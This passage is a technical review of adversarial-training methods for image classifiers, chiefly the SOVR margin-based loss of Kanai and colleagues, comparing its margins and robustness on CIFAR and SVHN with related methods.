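OVR is always larger than cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is −z_y plus the logarithm of Σ_k e^(z_k), while OVR replaces that sum with the product Π_k (1 + e^(z_k)). The product expands to the same sum plus other positive terms. For random logits with ten classes, OVR was about four times as large as cross-entropy.

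Their method, switching one-vs-the-rest (SOVR), applies OVR only to the samples with the smallest margins. For each minibatch, it does the following:

1. Generate a PGD example x' for every sample, using cross-entropy as usual.
2. Compute ℓ_LM at each x'.
3. Put the M percent of samples with the highest ℓ_LM in a set L, and the rest in a set S.
4. Update the weights to lower the sum of ℓ_CE over S plus λ times the sum of ℓ_OVR over L.

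With M = 40 and a minibatch of 128 images, SOVR applies OVR to 51 of them. It adds a sort but no extra attacks, so it takes about as long as ordinary adversarial training. Unlike the selection method of Ye and colleagues, SOVR still attacks every sample.

SOVR keeps the weight of easy samples at 1, so it avoids the drop in their margins that Kanai and colleagues blame for the weakness of GAIRAT and MAIL. But because SOVR ranks samples by the signed loss, it always puts confidently misclassified samples in L, including any that are mislabeled.

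### How quickly each loss raises a margin

To compare the two losses, Kanai and colleagues return to the model of a single sample whose logits all start at zero and which training can move directly. Each logit moves at a rate equal to the negative gradient of the loss, multiplied by a weight w. (This is gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with tiny steps.)

Under OVR, the true-class logit follows

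dz_y/dt = w / (1 + e^(z_y))

Multiplying both sides by (1 + e^(z_y)) and integrating from z_y = 0 gives

z_y + e^(z_y) = wt + 1

Every wrong-class logit follows the mirror image of this path, z_k = −z_y, so the logit margin is 2z_y. (The lemma in the paper has a sign error for the wrong classes, but the proof has the correct formula.)

Under cross-entropy, the wrong-class logits stay equal to one another and all the logits sum to zero. The logit margin m then satisfies

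e^m + (K − 1)m = Kwt + 1

For large t, z_y under OVR is close to log(wt), so the margin is close to 2 log(wt). Under cross-entropy, the margin is close to log(Kwt). The ratio of the OVR margin to the cross-entropy margin therefore approaches 2, whatever the weights and the number of classes.

The factor of 2 arises because OVR pushes each logit away from zero separately. The push on the true class fades as z_y grows, and the push on a wrong class fades as z_k falls, so each logit moves by about log t and the gap between them reaches about 2 log t. With cross-entropy, both pushes fade as the gap grows, so the gap reaches only about log t.

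The ratio approaches 2 extremely slowly. The table solves the two equations for w = 1.

| Time t | OVR margin | Cross-entropy margin, 10 classes | Ratio | Cross-entropy margin, 100 classes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.14 | 6.85 | 1.33 | 9.12 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 18.42 | 11.51 | 1.60 | 13.81 | 1.33 |
| 1,000,000 | 27.63 | 16.12 | 1.71 | 18.42 | 1.50 |

For large t, the ratio is roughly 2 log t / (log t + log K). With ten classes, it reaches 1.9 only at about t = 10^19.

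In real adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet-18, using the one-versus-the-rest (OVR) loss on every sample produced a mean margin 1.87 times as large as cross-entropy did. The ratio was 1.78 with WideResNet-34-10, 1.56 on CIFAR-100 and 1.76 on SVHN. Kanai and colleagues take these ratios as evidence that the simple model describes real training well.

The ratios show that OVR produces larger margins, but they don't support the factor of 2. In the ten-class model, a ratio of 1.87 occurs only when the margins are about 66 and 35. At a cross-entropy margin of 3.66, the mean for ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the model gives almost identical margins for the two losses. Most of the measured difference must therefore come from something the model omits, such as the weights that all samples share.

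The model correctly predicts an effect of the number of classes. With 100 classes, it gives cross-entropy the larger margin until t ≈ 98. On CIFAR-100, cross-entropy also had larger margins than OVR early in training and smaller ones later.

The analysis explains how OVR enlarges margins that are already large, but not how SOVR would raise margins near zero. When the true class ties with a wrong class, OVR and cross-entropy push the two logits apart at the same rate. For PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Kanai and colleagues set λ = 0.4, so SOVR pushes a sample on the boundary only 40% as hard as ordinary training does. In the ten-class model, SOVR pushes harder than ordinary training only once the margin is above about 5.

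### The effect on margins and robustness

In the histogram for CIFAR-10, the left peak, which contains the samples with large margins, was larger for SOVR than for ordinary adversarial training. Kanai and colleagues conclude that OVR moved difficult samples from the right peak into the left one. The histogram counts are consistent with this, but confirming it would require tracking individual images.

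The table compares SOVR with ordinary adversarial training (AT) and TRADES. TSOVR combines SOVR and TRADES by applying the switching rule to clean images and adding TRADES's penalty for a change in output under attack. The mean ℓ_LM column covers PGD examples of the training images, and the other columns give percentage accuracy on test images under AutoAttack.

| Setting | Mean ℓ_LM, AT | Mean ℓ_LM, SOVR | AT | SOVR | TRADES | TSOVR |
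|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | −3.66 | −4.34 | 48.0 | 49.4 | 48.8 | 49.8 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | −6.96 | −8.56 | 51.9 | 53.1 | 52.9 | 53.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | −2.41 | −2.44 | 23.7 | 24.3 | 23.2 | 24.6 |
| SVHN | −7.55 | −7.59 | 45.6 | 48.5 | 49.4 | 49.9 |

SOVR was more robust than ordinary adversarial training and all five importance-aware methods in every setting, and Kanai and colleagues report that the differences are statistically significant. SOVR's lead over TRADES was smaller than its lead over ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 but larger on CIFAR-100, and on SVHN TRADES was the more robust of the two. (The 24.3% on CIFAR-100 apparently comes from λ = 0.5. The paper names 0.6 as the setting, and a separate test with that value gave 24.6%.)

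On CIFAR-10, SOVR increased both the mean margin and robustness, as one would expect if small margins cause the weakness. On CIFAR-100 and SVHN, the mean margin changed by less than its variation between runs, but robust accuracy rose, with the largest gain of all (2.9 points) on SVHN. EWAT had a larger mean margin than SOVR on SVHN (9.32 against 7.59), but its robust accuracy was 0.9 points lower. MART also had a larger mean margin and lower robust accuracy than SOVR, though its mean margin varied too much between runs for the margin comparison to be reliable.

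SOVR may have raised margins near zero and lowered some very large ones, which could improve robustness without changing the mean.

SOVR's logit gradients on CIFAR-10 were about the same size as those of ordinary adversarial training, so its larger margins there are not just the result of larger logits. SOVR also had fewer samples that failed the gradient-based test for potential misclassification. On CIFAR-100 the two methods had similar failure rates, in line with their similar mean margins.

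The improvement would not have been visible under PGD alone. On CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet-18, SOVR's accuracy under 100-step PGD was 50.9%, below the 52.5% of ordinary adversarial training. SOVR was more accurate than ordinary adversarial training by 1.5 points under the Carlini–Wagner loss and by 0.9 points under SPSA. PGD accuracy overstated SOVR's robustness by 1.5 points and that of ordinary adversarial training by 4.5 points.

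On CIFAR-10 with the same network, SOVR's lead under AutoAttack grew from 1.4 points at 8/255 to 1.7 at 12/255, then fell to 0.7 at 16/255. On SVHN at 16/255, it did no better than ordinary adversarial training.

SOVR also improves robustness when combined with other methods. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) trains a network to keep its loss low when an adversary slightly changes its weights. On CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-34-10, replacing cross-entropy with SOVR raised the robust accuracy of AWP from 55.0% to 56.0%, and TSOVR raised it to 56.4%. With a million synthetic training images and WideResNet-28-10, SOVR and TSOVR both reached 60.9%, compared with 59.3% for cross-entropy and 60.1% for TRADES.

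Kanai and colleagues write that SOVR has the highest sum of clean and robust accuracy in almost all settings. CIFAR-100 is a clear exception. SOVR's accuracy there was 0.6 points higher than ordinary adversarial training's under AutoAttack but 0.9 points lower on clean data, so its sum was lower. EWAT, TRADES and MMA also had higher sums than SOVR.

These gains are small enough for the choice of settings to matter. SOVR has two settings that ordinary adversarial training lacks, and Kanai and colleagues tuned both by grid search on CIFAR-10. They also chose checkpoints by PGD accuracy on the test images, and gave SOVR a different initial learning rate from the other methods on SVHN and on CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet-18. When they tried SOVR's learning rate on the other methods, those methods became less robust. SOVR was also at least comparable to ordinary adversarial training at every value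 of M and λ they tested, so the improvement doesn't depend on one particular combination.

### When larger margins stop helping

Larger training margins do not always make a network more robust. Kanai and colleagues varied M on CIFAR-10 while keeping λ at 0.4. The mean margin on attacked training images kept growing up to M = 100, the setting that applies OVR to every sample, but robust accuracy under AutoAttack peaked at M = 40.

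The cause appears to be overfitting. The generalisation gap, here the difference between PGD accuracy on training and test images, widened as M increased. Raising λ with M fixed at 40 also increased the margins, widened the gap and eventually lowered robust accuracy.

The single-sample model suggests why OVR makes easy samples a problem. At a margin of 8 with ten classes, cross-entropy barely pushes the logits apart, while OVR pushes about four times as hard, even with λ = 0.4. The network then keeps adjusting to training images it already classifies correctly under attack, and these adjustments may not carry over to new images.

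The settings for TSOVR complicate the case for concentrating on difficult samples. For TSOVR with AWP, the best M was 100, so every sample got OVR and the ranking by margin had no effect. SOVR with AWP still used M = 40, so AWP alone does not remove the need to select samples. TSOVR applies OVR to clean images instead of attacked ones, which may make overfitting less of a problem.

### Other losses that target margins

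Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, tested losses meant to increase input margins. Their simplest version, adapted from earlier work by Elsayed and colleagues, estimates the distance to the strongest wrong class k as

R(x) = (z_y(x) − z_k(x)) / ‖∇z_y(x) − ∇z_k(x)‖_1

and adds a penalty when R is below a chosen minimum. Differentiating the denominator during training would be expensive, so they treat it as a constant. Each update can then increase R by raising the logit gap, but it has no incentive to make the logits less steep.

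The table covers VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and attacked at ε = 8/255. For each method, it gives the network with the highest accuracy under APGD-CE, AutoAttack's self-adjusting version of PGD with cross-entropy. Burn-in means an initial period of standard training.

| Training loss | Clean | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 89.24% | 0% | 0% |
| Penalty on estimated R | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
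| With burn-in | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| With burn-in and a large exponential penalty | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| Penalty on R, with the boundary found by FAB | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

The exponential version looks far more robust than DyART under APGD-CE, but AutoAttack defeats it on almost every image. Very large logits could explain the difference, as they did for the model by Atzmon and colleagues. Repeating APGD-CE with the logits divided by a constant would test this explanation.

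Brooks and colleagues conclude that burn-in and heavier penalties on small margins help. Their evidence comes almost entirely from APGD-CE. The exponential penalty scored slightly worse than the original penalty at the same weight. It reached 49% only after they increased its weight fortyfold, and they did not report the original penalty's score at that weight.

DyART is the method of Xu and colleagues, whose network was one of the two exceptions to margin consistency. It uses FAB to find the closest point on a smoothed decision boundary, then calculates how a change in the weights would move that boundary. Brooks and colleagues suspect that this more accurate gradient explains its robustness. Using FAB only to measure the distance did not help. Their comparison doesn't include a network trained with ordinary adversarial training, so it doesn't show whether DyART improves on that method.

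Liang, Qian and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* that unnecessarily large input margins reduce clean accuracy. When they increased ε during training, robust accuracy rose by less and less while clean accuracy kept falling. Their method therefore chooses ε for each sample based on its estimated input margin, and does not attack misclassified samples. They report higher clean accuracy than other adversarial training methods, with competitive robustness.

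Distillation gives the logit margin a finite target, whereas cross-entropy on a PGD example approaches its minimum only as the margins go to infinity. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) analyses a method that trains a student network to reproduce, on the attacked image, the probabilities a teacher network gives the clean image. The best margin between classes i and j is log(p_i/p_j), where p_i and p_j are the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives 0.7 to the true class and 0.2 to the strongest wrong class, the target margin is log 3.5, or about 1.25. Raising margins on easy samples past this target no longer lowers the loss, but the student now depends on the teacher's probabilities for each image.

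Weighting by margin has not disappeared either. *MLS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems can improve machine-learning methods, includes an adversarial training method written by GPT-5.4. Its attack maximises cross-entropy plus a term for the logit gap, and the training loss weights each sample by

0.35 + 0.65 · max(1 − p_y, σ(−m))

where m is the logit margin and σ is the logistic function. The weight never falls below 0.35, so an easy sample keeps at least about a third of the maximum weight, compared with about 1/55 in GAIRAT. This should limit the loss of margin on easy samples, but only a test with AutoAttack could establish whether the method is robust.

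Some difficult samples may stay vulnerable under any of these changes. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) describes SOVR as one of several attempts to balance clean and robust accuracy, and argues that progress has been limited. In that paper, Wang, Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with four methods, including ordinary adversarial training, TRADES and MART. For more than 80% of test images, either all four networks withstood ten-step PGD or none did. The same images therefore tend to remain vulnerable when the training loss changes, although the networks' shared architecture may explain some of this overlap.

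Their proposed remedy adds a dummy class for each original class, to which the network can assign attacked images that are hard to classify. If the network predicts the dummy class for cat, the system reports cat. The usual ℓ_LM would count this prediction as an error, because the dummy class has a larger logit than the true one. Measuring margins on such a network would require taking the larger logit of each class and its dummy before comparing classes. An attack would need the same change, since otherwise it could stop at the correct dummy class without causing an error.
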